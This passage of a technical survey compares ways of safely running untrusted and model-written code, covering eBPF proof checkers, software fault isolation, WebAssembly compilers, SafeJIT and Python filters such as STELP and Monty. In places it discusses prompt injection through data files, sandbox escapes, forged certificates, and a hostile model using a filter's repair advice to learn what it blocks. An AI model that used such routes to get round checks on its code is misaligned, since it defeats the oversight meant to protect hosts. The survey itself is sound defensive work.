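The 512 programs came from 1,588 compiled files. Many of the files were the same source code compiled with different settings, and Sun kept only those that led the verifier through different analyses. In a first reply that he called "not a review yet", Alexei Starovoitov (2025), an eBPF maintainer, had asked about the difference between the two numbers. He had looked at many of the failures and found lots of them similar, and he asked what gaps the verifier had beyond the three examples in Sun's paper. If a few patterns account for most of the rejections, improving the verifier to handle them might achieve much of the same gain without a proof checker.

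Proof-Carrying BPF moves the solver's work to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds the places where the verifier will get stuck and stores the certificates in the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver, which would suit a small computer on a robot. *Keel* credits this system and the Certificate Framework jointly with admitting thousands of rejected programs, but gives no separate figure for Proof-Carrying BPF.

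VEP, a system by Wu and colleagues, would replace the Linux verifier. The developer adds annotations to a C program, such as a statement that a loop counter stays between 0 and n. A tool outside the kernel uses them to prove the program safe, and a special compiler translates the code, annotations and proofs into bytecode. The kernel then needs only a small checker for the result. VEP accepted all 31 safe programs in the tests. The Linux verifier had rejected 13 of them, including seven string functions with loops.

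The annotations came to about one line for every five lines of code, and one for every three in the string functions. The proofs are far longer. One takes 138 lines to show that adding 1 to a number below 100 gives at most 100. VEP's kernel-side checker averaged 8.42 milliseconds on the kernel samples, compared with 0.94 for the Linux verifier. All three tools rejected the ten unsafe programs in the tests, but VEP caught them at the C stage, so the results give no evidence about how well its bytecode checker, which the kernel would rely on, handles unsafe code.

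### Thirteen defects in the checker

Wu and colleagues consider whether someone could alter a program and its proof to deceive the checker. They answer that this is as impossible as turning a proof of 0 = 0 into a proof of 0 = 1. That is true of a correct checker. Keel's developers, at Rutgers University, set out to prove that the Certificate Framework's checker was correct, and they found 13 defects in it:

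| Kind of defect | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that the checker did not check | 1 | It accepted any equation in such a step |
| Unsound rules | 6 | It could reach false conclusions from true ones |
| Missing checks on what a step refers to | 4 | It accepted the wrong kind of input or read from an invalid address |
| Other memory errors | 2 | It wrote outside an array or read from an invalid address |

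The developers showed that a kernel with this checker would accept forged certificates, and so could load unsafe programs. If the checker accepts a proof of even one false statement, the resulting contradiction can be used to prove anything, including that an unsafe program is safe.

The gaps also left steps unchecked in certificates written in good faith. In the programs from the framework's own evaluation, the checker skipped 7.2 per cent of the steps, including one of the 33 in the stack-trace proof. The skipped steps were correct.

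Sun had tested the checker on a large set of proofs, using tools that detected no memory errors. Some of the defects would be hard to find that way. For example, one rule that compares two products is valid for ordinary whole numbers, but gives the wrong answer when a product is too large for the computer and wraps around, as when 64 × 2 comes out as −128 in 8 bits. The developers noticed this when they tried to prove the rule and failed.

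### How Keel proves its checker correct

Keel is a replacement for that checker, and it reads the same certificates. The developers first wrote it as a mathematical function in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle and Coq, and proved that it accepts a certificate only if no input meets the condition.

Their argument has the same form as the one for the heater machine. The invariant is that every conclusion so far belongs to Cn(φ), the set of statements true of every input that meets the condition φ.

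```
Start:   there are no conclusions yet, so the invariant holds
Step:    if the earlier conclusions are in Cn(φ), so is the new one
End:     the last conclusion, "false", is in Cn(φ)
```

"False" is never true, so no input can satisfy φ. The middle line needs a separate proof for each of the 50 rules, just as the heater machine needed one for each of its nine instructions.

One of the 50 rules looks up identities such as "x > y means the same as y < x" in a table. Each of the table's 164 entries has its own proof, and a general theorem shows that the rule is sound as long as every entry is. A kernel developer can therefore add an identity by proving only that entry. As a trial, the Keel team added 13 identities by writing 633 lines of Lean, without changing any C function, whereas changes to CertrBPF's interpreter required new proofs about the interpreter itself.

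The Lean version cannot run in the Linux kernel because the kernel lacks a library it depends on. The team therefore rewrote the checker in about 6,600 lines of EmbC, a small subset of C that they had defined in Lean. They proved that this version accepts a certificate only if the Lean version does, never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, and frees all the memory it allocates. The proof covers every result the kernel might return, including a failure to allocate memory. If allocation fails, the checker may reject a valid certificate, which stops a safe program from running but does not compromise safety. The proof linking the two versions is 52,398 lines long and is by far the largest part of the work, as it was for CertrBPF.

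The checker also has to be safe from certificates that are small but very slow to check. Keel has two counters, one for work and one for memory, which start at values proportional to the size of the input. Before any operation whose cost depends on the input, it subtracts that cost from the counters, and it rejects the certificate if too little is left. This is the same idea as fuel, applied to the checker. For an input of B bytes, the team proved that

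```
time   ≤ R × W(B)
memory ≤ M(B)
```

where W(B) and M(B) grow in proportion to B and R is a fixed number. Time here means steps of the EmbC model, so the theorem does not give a limit in seconds. Without the counters, checking the ten largest certificates was only 2 per cent faster, and no certificate in the tests ran out of either budget.

The team compared the two checkers on the 1,588 program files that Sun had collected. With either checker, the kernel loaded the same 1,226 and rejected the same 362. Of 1,891 separate certificates, both checkers accepted 1,522, and Keel accepted another 16 valid ones that the old checker had wrongly rejected. The team also made 64 million test certificates by altering existing ones, and Keel did not crash, hang or leak memory on any of them. Keel rejected the forged certificates that the old checker had accepted.

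Keel is also 1.3 times faster overall inside the kernel. The 98.6 per cent of certificates that are small take 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker, but the median for the other 1.4 per cent fell from 110 microseconds to 55. Most of the gain comes from storing each expression only once, so the checker can check whether two expressions are identical by comparing two numbers. Keel's peak memory use is slightly higher, typically 13 kilobytes against 10.

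### What remains trusted

Keel's guarantee depends on several parts that the team did not prove correct:

- the eBPF verifier, which states the condition
- the definition of fixed-width arithmetic in Lean
- the definition of EmbC, and the description of the seven kernel functions that the checker calls
- a 268-line program that prints the EmbC version as ordinary C
- the C compiler.

The team reduced the risk in the third item by proving that EmbC agrees with CompCert's definition of C. Lean itself must also be correct.

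The verifier is the largest part of the trusted base and the most likely to contain a mistake. If an error made it record the 800-byte buffer as 900 bytes long, the certificate would prove only that no write goes past byte 900, and Keel would correctly accept it. The verifier also approves most instructions from its own ranges, without a certificate. A proved checker keeps the extra programs from adding a new weakness, but it does not fix mistakes in the existing verifier. Sun's proposal adds to this part of the trusted base, since about 1,400 lines of his first set of patches are changes to the verifier, including the code that states the conditions.

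VEP avoids this dependence because its checker works out the conditions itself from the bytecode. However, the kernel's safety would then depend on the checker being correct. Wu and colleagues proved some of the checker's rules in Coq, but they report no proof of its code. The checker also relies on descriptions of the kernel functions that programs may call. Wu and colleagues wrote these descriptions from the official documentation.

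### Compiling from a typed language

Another way to avoid rejections is to write the program in a language that cannot express most of the errors. *BeePL* (Priya, Besson and colleagues, 2025) presents such a language for eBPF. For example, a table lookup may find nothing, and a C program that doesn't check for this will use an invalid address. In BeePL, the type of the result includes "nothing", and the program does not compile unless it handles both cases. The language also has no arithmetic on addresses, and every loop has a limit.

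Some errors depend on values that are known only when the program runs, so the BeePL compiler adds run-time checks for them. For example, it replaces a / b with "if b is 0, the result is 0, otherwise a / b". This prevents division by zero, but the program continues with a result that may be wrong. If a heater's program averages the readings of several sensors and none of them reply, it would compute an average of 0 degrees and turn the heat up to full.

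The BeePL compiler translates programs to C and then to eBPF bytecode. For the second stage, Priya and colleagues added 33,635 lines of Rocq code to CompCert and proved in Rocq that the translation from C to bytecode preserves the program's behavior. They proved the type system sound only on paper, so no proof assistant has checked that proof. They also examined ten published eBPF vulnerabilities and argue that BeePL's design excludes each one.

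BeePL is meant to let developers do without the kernel's verifier. It can't yet, because it does not check how much stack memory a program uses and only partly checks calls to kernel functions. It is also hard to use on untrusted code, because the kernel receives bytecode, and nothing in the bytecode shows which compiler produced it. To rely on BeePL, the host would have to receive the source code and compile it itself, which would make the compiler part of the trusted base. That is reasonable for code from a model, which usually arrives as source code anyway. A certificate, by contrast, can come from anyone, together with bytecode from any compiler.

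### A new proof for every rewrite

Each new version of a program has to be verified. This was a minor drawback when a person wrote a driver and left it unchanged for years, but a model may revise a scheduler several times an hour, which can make repeated verification a larger problem.

Automatic certificates remove most of the human work. With the Certificate Framework, nobody writes any part of the proof, because the verifier generates the condition and the solver searches for a proof of it. A revision then takes some computing time for the search and, in nearly all cases, a few microseconds for each check. This seems to answer the complaint about effort well enough.

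It is a weaker answer to the complaint about uncertainty. Of Sun's 512 programs, 109 still failed, and a small change can cause an accepted program to be rejected even when its behaviour stays the same. If a model improves a scheduler, the new version may not load, even though it is as safe as the old one and an interpreter would have run it. Zheng and colleagues found that the error message reports where the verifier stopped, not where the program lost the information needed for the proof, so it gives little help with the repair.

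VEP can prove more, but it needs annotations, which Wu and colleagues suggest language models could supply. Models have already helped with much harder proofs in Keel, whose developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop the Lean proofs and much of the checker. The developers chose the theorems themselves, and Lean checked every proof, so a model's mistake in a proof could waste time but could not make a false theorem pass.

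The choice of specification matters more when whoever writes the program also writes the specification. Wu and colleagues give two specifications for a function that fills an array with one character. The first requires the array to end up full of that character. The second requires only that the array still hold the right number of characters, so a function that filled it with the wrong character would also have a valid proof.

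## Compiling to machine code with the checks built in

A sandboxing compiler puts the checks into the machine code it produces, so it can accept almost any program without anyone having to prove anything about it. The compiled program can run within a few per cent of full speed, whereas an interpreter is slow and a static verifier rejects some safe programs.

Compiling the checks into the machine code suits programs that a model rewrites often, since each new version only needs to be compiled again. However, safety then depends on a compiler, which is usually a very large program, and an attacker may have chosen its input.

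### Forcing every address into the sandbox

The oldest technique of this kind is software fault isolation, which changes a bad address into a harmless one. Suppose the heater machine's 16 words of memory occupy addresses 64 to 79 of the host's memory. Before each access, the compiled program keeps only the last four bits of the address and adds 64, the base of the sandbox:

| Address in the program | In binary | Last four bits | Address after adding 64 |
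|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | `101` | 5 | 69 |
| 15 | `1111` | 15 | 79 |
| 16 | `10000` | 0 | 64 |
| 1,000 | `1111101000` | 8 | 72 |

Four bits can only hold a number from 0 to 15, so the result is always between 64 and 79. The check is fast because it needs no comparison or branch.

But this also makes errors harder to notice. The heater machine's interpreter trapped when a faulty program tried to read word 16, but the compiled version reads word 0 and continues. If that word contains 0, the program treats the room temperature as 0 degrees and calls `set_heater` with 210 per cent.

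Yedidia (2024), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, applies the technique to ARM64, the processor family in Apple's computers and many cloud servers. Each sandbox in his system, LFI, is 4 GiB in size, so the guard keeps the last 32 bits of an address. One ARM64 instruction can extract those bits and add the base:

```
Before:   ldr x0, [x1]              load from the address in x1

After:    add x18, x21, w1, uxtw    x18 = base + last 32 bits of x1
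          ldr x0, [x18]             load from the address in x18
```

x21 holds the base, and no instruction in the program may change it. Only the guard may write to x18, so x18 always contains an address inside the sandbox. A hostile program that skips the guard by jumping straight to the load therefore still reads from inside the sandbox. For the simplest loads and stores, ARM64 can also do the guard's arithmetic as part of the access, with no added overhead.

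An eight-byte read that begins at the last byte of the sandbox would run past the end, so LFI leaves a gap of unmapped memory on each side, and the processor traps if the program touches it. Jumps through a register need the same kind of guard as loads. LFI also bans system calls, so a program has to go through LFI's runtime to open a file or send data.

Google's Native Client brought software fault isolation (SFI) to the Chrome browser. This was harder on x86 processors because their instructions vary in length, and a jump into the middle of one can make the processor read the remaining bytes as a different instruction. Native Client padded the code so that jumps could land only at known positions. *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead* (Emamdoost and McCamant, 2018) reports that removing some of the padding, where the overlapping instructions were also safe, cut running time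 by an average of 8.6 per cent on 32-bit x86.

Native Client also took a lot of work to maintain. According to *Gobi* (2019), Google largely rewrote it to move from 32-bit to 64-bit x86, and did not carry its changes to the LLVM compiler past a version from late 2015. WebAssembly then replaced Native Client in browsers. Yedidia avoided this maintenance work by having LFI edit the assembly text that an ordinary compiler produces. LLVM's documentation now covers LFI and lists device drivers among the existing code that it is meant to sandbox.

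### WebAssembly's rules

WebAssembly applies restrictions earlier, to the language that the sandboxing compiler reads. An untrusted program arrives as a module containing functions, data and a list of imports. Compilers for C, Rust, Go and many other languages can produce these modules. According to *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022), WebAssembly has fewer than 200 instructions, compared with roughly 1,500 to 6,000 in 64-bit x86.

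Before a module runs, a validator goes through each function and tracks the types of the values on its stack. An instruction that multiplies two 32-bit integers is valid only if the top two values on the stack are 32-bit integers. Run-time checks catch out-of-range addresses, so the validator doesn't have to work out how large an address might become. The eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs because it has to work this out before they run.

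Control flow is structured, so a jump can only go to the start or end of a block that encloses it. A module can choose which function to call at run time, but only from a table, and the engine checks that the function has the expected type. The engine also keeps return addresses on a separate stack that the module cannot reach (Ou and Yang, 2026, *WebAssembly Based Portable and Secure Sensor Interface for Internet of Things*). These restrictions prevent a module from jumping past a check.

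A WebAssembly program keeps its data in a linear memory, a row of bytes numbered from 0, whose length is a multiple of 64 KiB. Any access beyond the end must trap. An engine can enforce this by comparing every address with the current length. Alternatively, because a 32-bit address cannot go beyond 4 GiB, the engine can reserve that much address space, leave the unused part unmapped, and let the processor trap on any access to it. The second method avoids the comparison but needs memory hardware that many small chips lack.

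A module can still overwrite its own data by mistake, but not its code or the host's data, and it has no instruction for opening a file or using the network. The only outside functions it can call are the ones it imports, so the import list works as a list of capabilities. For example, a heater module would import `read_temperature` and `set_heater`. An engine can also compile a fuel counter into the code.

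These rules apply to WebAssembly, but the processor runs the machine code that the compiler produces from it. Bosamiya and colleagues list defects in browsers and server engines that broke the isolation, so a further argument is needed to show that the compiled code is safe.

### Proving the compiler

Bosamiya and colleagues built vWasm, a compiler from WebAssembly to 64-bit x86, and proved its sandboxing in F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. vWasm's front end translates the module into simple instructions, a sandboxing pass adds the checks, and a printer writes the result as assembly text.

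Only the sandboxing pass has a proof. Its theorem uses a model of the processor with a flag that stays "ok" until the program does something invalid, such as accessing memory outside the sandbox. Leaving out a few conditions on the starting state, it is:

```
for every input program c and every number of steps n:
    if the pass turns c into c' and the starting state is ok,
    then the state after n steps of c' is ok
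```

Since c can be any program, mistakes or complicated, unchecked optimizations in the front end don't endanger the host. A conventional compiler proof would have to cover the front end too, because it would have to show that c' computes what the original module computes. vWasm's theorem doesn't show this, so a front-end defect could still swap the operands of a subtraction and make a correct heater program heat a hot room.

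The proof works on groups of instructions. Bosamiya and colleagues first show that a program can enter a group only at its start and leave it only at its end, so it cannot skip a check inside. They then show that each group keeps the flag at "ok". Like LFI, vWasm usually forces addresses into range instead of trapping, although the WebAssembly standard requires a trap.

The printer and the assembler that turns its text into machine code both come after the proved stage, so a defect in either could still let a program escape the sandbox. The trusted base also includes the processor model, F*, the solver F* relies on, and the compiler for OCaml, the language vWasm finally runs in.

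The same team's rWasm translates a module into Rust code that uses no unsafe operations, so the Rust compiler guarantees memory safety and no new proof is needed. Mistakes in rWasm itself can't harm the host, but a defect in the Rust compiler, which is large and not fully proven correct, could break the sandbox. rWasm was about as fast as engines built for performance, while vWasm was faster than interpreters but slower than unverified compilers.

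### Checking each compiled program

A small checker can instead inspect the machine code after compilation. Safety then no longer depends on the compiler, so the program's supplier can compile it on their own machine. If a compiler defect leaves out a guard, the checker rejects the program and it does not run. The checker still accepts code that is safe but behaves incorrectly because of a compiler defect.

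Native Client used a special compiler to build the checks into the machine code and make that code easy for a validator in the browser to verify. RockSalt is a later validator that checks code against the same rules. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) describes RockSalt's correctness proof, written in Rocq against a model of the x86 processor.

VeriWasm does the same for x86 code compiled from WebAssembly, but the compiler was not designed to make its output easy to check. The checker must therefore work out why each memory access is safe, as the eBPF verifier does. VeriWasm missed a defect that broke the sandbox in two engines, Wasmtime and Lucet, because its specification treated signed and unsigned numbers incorrectly.

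LFI's verifier has an easier task because it checks each instruction separately against a list of permitted ones. It took less than 0.3 seconds to check each test program on a laptop. But earlier versions had defects because some permitted instructions changed registers in ways the developers had not expected.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, therefore proved the list safe. Their invariant I resembles the heater machine's. It requires that x21 holds the base, that x18 and the stack pointer stay within the sandbox or just beside it, and that the program counter stays inside. For every instruction on the list, they proved:

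```
if I holds before the instruction, then
    no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and
    either the program ends or I holds afterwards
```

The heater proof had nine cases, but an ARM64 instruction is 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion possible ones. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the verifier on all of them, then used a solver and a formal description of the processor to check that each accepted instruction preserves the invariant, which is only about 20 lines long. This took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each of LFI's two memory layouts.

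The search found gaps in LFI's written specification but no defects in the verifier. It did not cover LFI's runtime, which carries out requests such as opening a file, or the 64-bit x86 version of LFI. On x86, some permitted operations are sequences of several instructions, and there are too many of these sequences to try one by one.

### Proving the finished executable

The most demanding option is a proof about the bytes the processor will run. In *SafeJIT*, Ebner (2026) reports such a proof for a small JavaScript engine. JavaScript is convenient for generated scripts but hard to compile safely, because a variable may hold a number and later an array.

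Fast JavaScript engines use a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while the program runs. SafeJIT starts each function in an interpreter and records the types of the values each operation handles. After 200 calls or 200 passes through a loop, it compiles the function, assuming the types will stay the same. If an addition has only been given whole numbers, the compiled code checks that the operands are whole numbers and then uses whole-number addition. If the check fails, execution returns to the interpreter.

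Much of the speed comes from leaving out checks that seem redundant. If the compiler removes one that was needed, the code may treat a number as the address of an array, and an attacker can use that mistake to take over the engine. Ebner cites a Microsoft finding that about 45 per cent of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine since 2019 were related to its just-in-time compiler.

The theorem is that the executable never gets stuck, whatever JavaScript program, command-line options and files it receives. Ebner defines the machine's steps so that a crash is a state with no next step. Crashes here include illegal instructions, access to unmapped or protected memory, running code that the processor has not been told to reload, and malformed system calls. On RISC-V, the theorem applies to the raw bytes of the executable file. On 64-bit x86, an unproved script first extracts the program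 from the file, so that script must also be trusted.

The engine writes some of its machine code only after it receives the JavaScript program, so that code cannot be examined in advance. Ebner's proof first shows that a mathematical model of the just-in-time compiler produces safe code for every valid function and every record of types. It then shows that the compiler inside the executable writes exactly the code that the model specifies. Because the proof is about the finished bytes, the C compiler, assembler and linker that built the engine are not in the trusted base. A defect in any of them could make the engine compute wrong answers, but it could not make the proved executable crash in the model.

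#### The assumed machine

The processor models are written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The RISC-V model is the official one and the x86 model is independent work. Ebner's model of a Linux process surrounds them and has a single thread and no signals or interrupts. It includes a contract for each system call the engine uses, of which there are twelve on RISC-V. Any of these calls may fail at any time, except the two that end the process.

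That model originally had two errors. It left out the processor's instruction cache, which can hold an old copy of code that the engine has just replaced, and it allowed for only the fairly low memory addresses that Linux was assumed to hand out. The engine relied on the same assumptions, so the proof succeeded. An AI agent reviewing the work, based on a different AI model from the one that wrote the proofs, pointed out both errors. When the agents corrected them, the proofs failed and the engine needed repairs.

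#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not rule out wrong answers, infinite loops, memory leaks or timing attacks in SafeJIT. The engine supports a subset of JavaScript that excludes closures, exceptions and `eval`. Its compiler lacks the heavy optimizations where, according to Ebner, most defects in commercial engines occur.

For a control program, the theorem's most important limitation is that every well-formed system call counts as safe, even one that writes the wrong data to a file. Scripts cannot open files because SafeJIT's JavaScript has no function for it, but this restriction is not part of the theorem. Anyone who added `set_heater` to the host would also have to extend the proof to cover it.

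An engine that exited immediately would also satisfy the theorem. Ebner rules this out with evidence from outside the theorem. The proof ties the real compiler to the model, tests compare the model's output with code the engine generated, and benchmarks show that the generated code runs and speeds programs up. This evidence is convincing for the compiler. A smaller gap is that the theorem would be true but worthless if its starting state were impossible. Ebner has confirmed that suitable register contents exist, but not yet that the whole starting state does.

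#### Speed and cost

On 64-bit x86, SafeJIT's compiled code ran 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast as its interpreter on four small benchmarks. A loop of five million steps took 0.148 seconds compiled and 0.438 seconds interpreted. Node.js 18, a widely used JavaScript system, took 0.141 seconds, but about 0.09 seconds of that was startup. Excluding startup, Node.js was about 2.9 times as fast as SafeJIT's compiled code on the loop and about half as fast on a recursive function. On RISC-V, the compiled code ran 2 to 25 times as fast as the interpreter, measured in an emulator.

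The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, and the proofs have about 485,000 lines of Lean. AI agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote nearly all of this code in four weeks, and one researcher guided them with about 180 prompts. An agent also wrote the paper. As with Keel, Lean checks the proofs, but people still have to review the theorem statement and the process model. Ebner has not released either, so outsiders cannot check them yet.

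### Overheads of compiled sandboxes

Most of the measurements below use SPEC, a standard set of processor-intensive programs. *Not So Fast* (2019) was an early comparison of WebAssembly with native code, and browsers have changed since.

| System | Benchmark | Baseline | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFI on an Apple M1 (Yedidia) | 14 programs from SPEC 2017 | The same programs without guards | 6.4 per cent |
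| LFI on a Google cloud server (Yedidia) | The same 14 programs | The same programs without guards | 7.3 per cent |
| WebAssembly in Chrome (*Not So Fast*) | SPEC 2006 and 2017 | Native code | 55 per cent |
| WebAssembly in Firefox (*Not So Fast*) | SPEC 2006 and 2017 | Native code | 45 per cent |
| WebAssembly on a 64 MHz microcontroller (Ou and Yang) | Reading sensors | Native code | 6 per cent |

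LFI's highest overhead on the M1 was 17 per cent. Yedidia compared it with several WebAssembly engines on the seven programs that all of them could run, and LFI had less than half their overhead on average. Guarding only writes and jumps reduced LFI's overhead to around 1 per cent, but a program could then read other programs' data. The microcontroller result is encouraging for devices like the heater, because most of the extra time went on starting the WebAssembly runtime, which happens once.

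A motor controller that needs 0.2 milliseconds of native computation would need about 0.21 milliseconds with a 7 per cent overhead. This is well within the one-millisecond limit, which an interpreter could miss.

These figures do not include full protection against Spectre attacks. Processors predict the outcome of a check and run ahead, and the work they discard after a wrong prediction can leave traces that reveal secret data. *Swivel* (2021) hardened compiled WebAssembly against this. With the strictest protection, a set of short benchmarks took 61.9 per cent longer in one version of Swivel and 99.7 per cent longer in the other than with the unmodified Lucet compiler. LFI protects only against basic Spectre attacks, and the proofs of vWasm and SafeJIT do not cover Spectre.

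New hardware may make the checks faster. *Cage* (2024) used the memory tags of a recent ARM chip to enforce the sandbox for 64-bit WebAssembly, which can use far more than 4 GiB of memory. On a Pixel 8 phone, programs ran between 2.1 and 29.2 per cent faster than ordinary 64-bit WebAssembly, depending on the type of processor core. *Hardware-Assisted Fault Isolation* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a processor extension that would also address Spectre, but it needs new chips.

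### How much must be correct

| Design | Main trusted part | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interpreter | RIOT's interpreter and preliminary checker | 500 lines of C |
| WebAssembly compiled with Cranelift | The compiler | 200,000 lines |
| WebAssembly compiled with LLVM | The compiler | More than 2 million lines |
| LFI | The core of the verifier | 300 lines of Rust |

An unverified WebAssembly compiler is thus hundreds or thousands of times the size of a plain interpreter. LFI's figure is too low because it leaves out the programs that decode the machine code and read the file, as well as the list of instruction definitions. Yedidia says these are larger than he would like.

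The interpreter's 500-line count also excludes the C compiler that translates it, and a defect in that compiler could remove a check. The same defect would be much easier to exploit in a sandboxing compiler, such as one for WebAssembly, because it processes whatever an attacker sends. The C compiler compiles the interpreter only once, from code that the host's own developers wrote. SafeJIT's proof removes the C compiler from the trusted base and relies instead on the two Sail models, the process model and Lean.

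Every design also includes host functions. LFI's runtime can open files, start processes and allocate memory, and Yedidia compares it to a small Unix-like operating system. The heater machine supplied only two functions. A host that needs no more than that could run compiled code with a much smaller runtime, so less code would have to be correct.

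## Giving the model a smaller programming language

Flerlage and colleagues had their models write robot programs in Python because it is popular and common in models' training data. A developer can restrict Python directly by removing the constructs that could do harm, so the model still writes in a language close to the one it was trained on.

A refusal is also easy to act on. The error message can identify a call on line 7 to a function that isn't on the list, whereas the eBPF verifier often reports only the instruction where verification failed. In *STELP*, Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) turned such errors into written advice for the model that had produced the programs. The model repaired 90.2 per cent of the programs in fewer than two retries, though about 8 per cent went past ten.

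The strength of the guarantee depends on what runs the program afterwards, which may be the ordinary Python interpreter, a new interpreter that supports only part of Python, or a compiler for a language so small that every valid program is safe.

### Filtering ordinary Python

Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, describe a tool that searches DNA and RNA for biologically meaningful patterns. A model writes short Python functions, each of which computes one property of a sequence, such as the share of the bases G and C. The prompts contain rows from the user's data, so a malicious data file could influence the code. SeqMaestro therefore applies three checks:

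- It parses the code into a syntax tree, a data structure that represents the program's grammar, and inspects the tree. Imports must come from a short list. The code may not mention `open`, `eval`, `exec`, `compile` or `getattr`, or any attribute whose name begins with two underscores.
- It runs the code with a minimal set of built-in functions and a restricted way of importing modules.
- It compiles the tree that it inspected and never parses the text a second time, so the code that runs is the code that passed.

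SeqMaestro discards any function that fails and counts the failures. If a prompt starts to produce unusable code, the number of candidates visibly falls.

The weakness is the ordinary Python interpreter, which can open files, start processes and use the network. The checks block only the usual ways of doing so. Python objects lead to one another through their attributes, so the filter is safe only if no chain of permitted steps leads from the values a program holds to a function it must not reach. To prove that, someone would have to examine every permitted operation on every kind of object the program could obtain, in an interpreter that nobody designed for the purpose, whereas the heater machine needed only nine cases. Python sandboxes have a long record of defects. Saveliev and colleagues say that their checks make "accidental or casual misuse difficult", but that a patient adversary with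 a Python interpreter "is stopped only by isolating the process", which they have not attempted.

That is a reasonable choice for a research tool whose users mostly supply their own data, but it would be a poor one for a service that accepts files from strangers. The filter also covered only some of the model-written code in the published runs, because the agent in charge had shell access and could write more code itself.

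STELP, from the bank Capital One, is a more elaborate filter. The user lists the permitted grammar, built-in functions, modules and tools. STELP checks the program's syntax tree against parts of this list, then executes the tree piece by piece with ordinary Python, applying further controls as it goes. In the safety tests, STELP limited each loop to 100,000 repetitions and each program to 200 milliseconds.

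For those tests, Shinde and colleagues started with 164 safe programs from HumanEval, a standard set of short coding exercises. A model made unsafe versions of them by inserting one of twelve kinds of defect, such as an endless loop or an attempt to read a system file, and human annotators kept the 470 valid results. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1 per cent of the safe programs. CodeShield, a Meta tool that checks code for known insecure patterns, blocked 68 per cent of the unsafe programs and allowed 93 per cent of the safe ones.

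These results are weaker than they look, because Shinde and colleagues wrote the configuration by hand to grant only the permissions that the benchmark's own safe programs needed. Coding exercises need no files, network or tools, so its list of allowed functions could leave out almost everything that the inserted defects relied on. STELP stopped 311 of the 470 programs for calling a function not on the list, and another 70 for containing a loop that began with `while True`. A further 30 stopped on faults such as a wrong type or a division by zero, which ordinary Python also reports as errors. No attacker tried to get around the list. A real task that needs files would require a longer list, and the tests give no evidence of how well a longer list would work.

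STELP also runs some checks only when it reaches the relevant line. In one of the paper's examples, a program uses permitted tools to search Wikipedia and add a record to a database, then tries to open a network connection. STELP stops the program there, after the search and the database change have already happened. The advice about repairs can also help a hostile model, since it receives the same explanation of what the filter refused as an honest one.

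STELP produced the expected output for all 361 harmless test programs that fitted its configuration. In a timing test of 262 programs, the median delay was 0.19 milliseconds and the longest was 520 milliseconds.

### A new interpreter for part of Python

Monty, made by the software company Pydantic, is a separate interpreter written in Rust that runs a subset of Python 3.14 without using the ordinary interpreter. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that Monty differs from a filter because no operation in its bytecode opens a file, reads an environment variable, connects to the network or starts a process. Because the interpreter lacks these abilities, a program cannot find a hidden route to them.

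SeqMaestro and STELP, for example, have to ban `eval` and `exec`, which run a piece of text as code, because the ordinary interpreter would run that text without the filter's checks. Monty can allow them because the new code runs in the same interpreter, under the same limits as the code that called it.

A Monty program can affect the outside world only through what the host supplies. The heater program could be a single line:

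```
set_heater(max(0, (21 - read_temperature()) * 10))
```

It would run as follows:

1. Monty reaches `read_temperature`, which the program does not define, and suspends.
2. The host finds the name among the functions it has supplied, calls the function and returns the result, 18.
3. Monty computes 30 and suspends again, with a request to call `set_heater` with the argument 30.
4. The host sets the heater, and the program ends.

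The host can save a suspended program's entire state as a string of bytes and resume the program later. Pydantic's product overview, *Monty*, recommends this for slow calls and for actions that a person has to approve. For example, a request to heat a building overnight could wait until the caretaker had read it, and no process would have to keep running in the meantime.

The host can also give a program access to selected methods of an object or to a directory, which appears inside the sandbox under a made-up path. By default, a program can read the clock and get random numbers, though the host can change both settings.

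Host functions run outside the sandbox with all the host's permissions. If a developer supplies a function that reads whatever file the program names, the program can read any file the host can, even though Monty itself has no file access. Such mistakes are easy to make. In a public contest to break Monty, one early finding came from the host's side, and Pydantic traced it to a component for supplying files and settings. The component's author wrote that he had misused it himself because its interface was so bad.

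#### Limits on memory and time

Where it can, Monty enforces its memory limit before it allocates memory. The expression `'x' * 10**12` would produce a string of a trillion characters, and Monty raises an error without trying to build it. The heater machine needed no such check because each of its instructions handles one number. In Python, a single short expression can use up all of a computer's memory, and counting instructions would not prevent this.

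The documentation is frank about where these limits fall short:

- The memory limit counts the bytes that the interpreter requests, which is less than the process actually uses.
- The clock stops while a host function runs, and it starts again from zero with each new piece of code, so the host has to limit the total for a session itself.
- Monty checks the time only at certain points in a run. A stuck interpreter needs a deadline from outside, and local installations have none unless the developer sets one.
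- After a program exceeds a memory or time limit, its memory may be corrupt. Pydantic tells developers to discard the session, but Monty does not do it for them.

The last of these differs from the heater machine, where a trap leaves the state unchanged. A developer who caught the error and continued might get wrong results without warning. Pydantic reduces the danger to the host by running each session of its Python package in a separate process whose environment variables contain none of the host's secrets. If the interpreter crashes, the host loses the session and starts a new process.

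#### Speed, tests and current status

By Pydantic's own measurements, Monty takes 1.2 milliseconds to provide a sandbox and run ten commands, compared with 200 milliseconds for the WebAssembly engine Wasmtime, 900 for a local Docker container and 1,900 for a remote sandboxing service. Pydantic discloses two differences in the test that favour Monty. Monty takes a process that is already running from a pool, while the others start from nothing. It also keeps the session open between commands, while the Wasmtime and container set-ups repeat all the earlier commands each time. Monty would probably still be faster in a fairer test, because the gap is so large.

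In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) gets Monty working in a web browser and praises its size, speed and strict limits, but he does not try to break it. The best outside evidence on its security comes from the contest Pydantic ran in April 2026. *Hack Monty 2* (Colvin, 2026) reports that Pydantic put a secret on a server, with Monty as the only barrier, and offered $5,000 to anyone who could read it. About 650 addresses sent some 1.5 million requests, and someone obtained the secret in less than 48 hours.

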